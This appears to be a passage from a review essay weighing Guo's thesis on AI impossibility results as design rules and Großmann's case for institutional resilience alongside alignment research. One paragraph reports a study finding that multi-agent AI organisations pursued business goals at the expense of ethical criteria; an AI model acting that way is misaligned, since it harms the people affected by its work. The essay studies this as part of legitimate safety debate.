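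Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), treats impossibility results as design specifications. Each of its 16 specifications has a boundary that developers can compute, a penalty for crossing it, and a design rule. The main one concerns how many reasoning steps a language model can carry out before its accuracy collapses. According to Guo, this limit depends on the number and width of the model's layers, and training cannot raise it. The measured limits for 12 architectures lie between 19 and 31 steps. Developers can give longer computations to external tools.

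Treating a limit as a design rule suits limits with a measurable boundary. Pérez-Acle's theorem on time limits has such a boundary, and a sandbox is the natural response. Quantilisation and agents built to halt also work around a limit. But Arrow's theorem only lists conditions that conflict, and no calculation shows which to give up, so the claim in Guo's thesis that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule is too strong. Meeting each specification separately may not be enough either. Of the six pairings between the thesis's main areas, Guo proves a combined result for one, reports an obstacle for another, and leaves four open.

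Großmann argues that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that society already needs. He would put resources into monitoring AI's effects, holding those who deploy it responsible, and preparing institutions for problems such as AI agents flooding public bodies with comments. He still considers alignment research one form of risk control.

One of his reasons is that individually aligned systems can behave badly together. He cites Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. This is also a reason to doubt that a collection of narrow systems will be safe just because each one is.

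Großmann holds alignment to a stricter standard than his alternative, institutional resilience. He correctly objects that rare failures add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses would fail 1,000 times in a billion. Yet nobody can guarantee that institutions will withstand every shock, and monitoring doesn't help after an irreversible disaster. Institutions also cope better with fewer failures, so moving money from alignment research to resilience could make their job harder.
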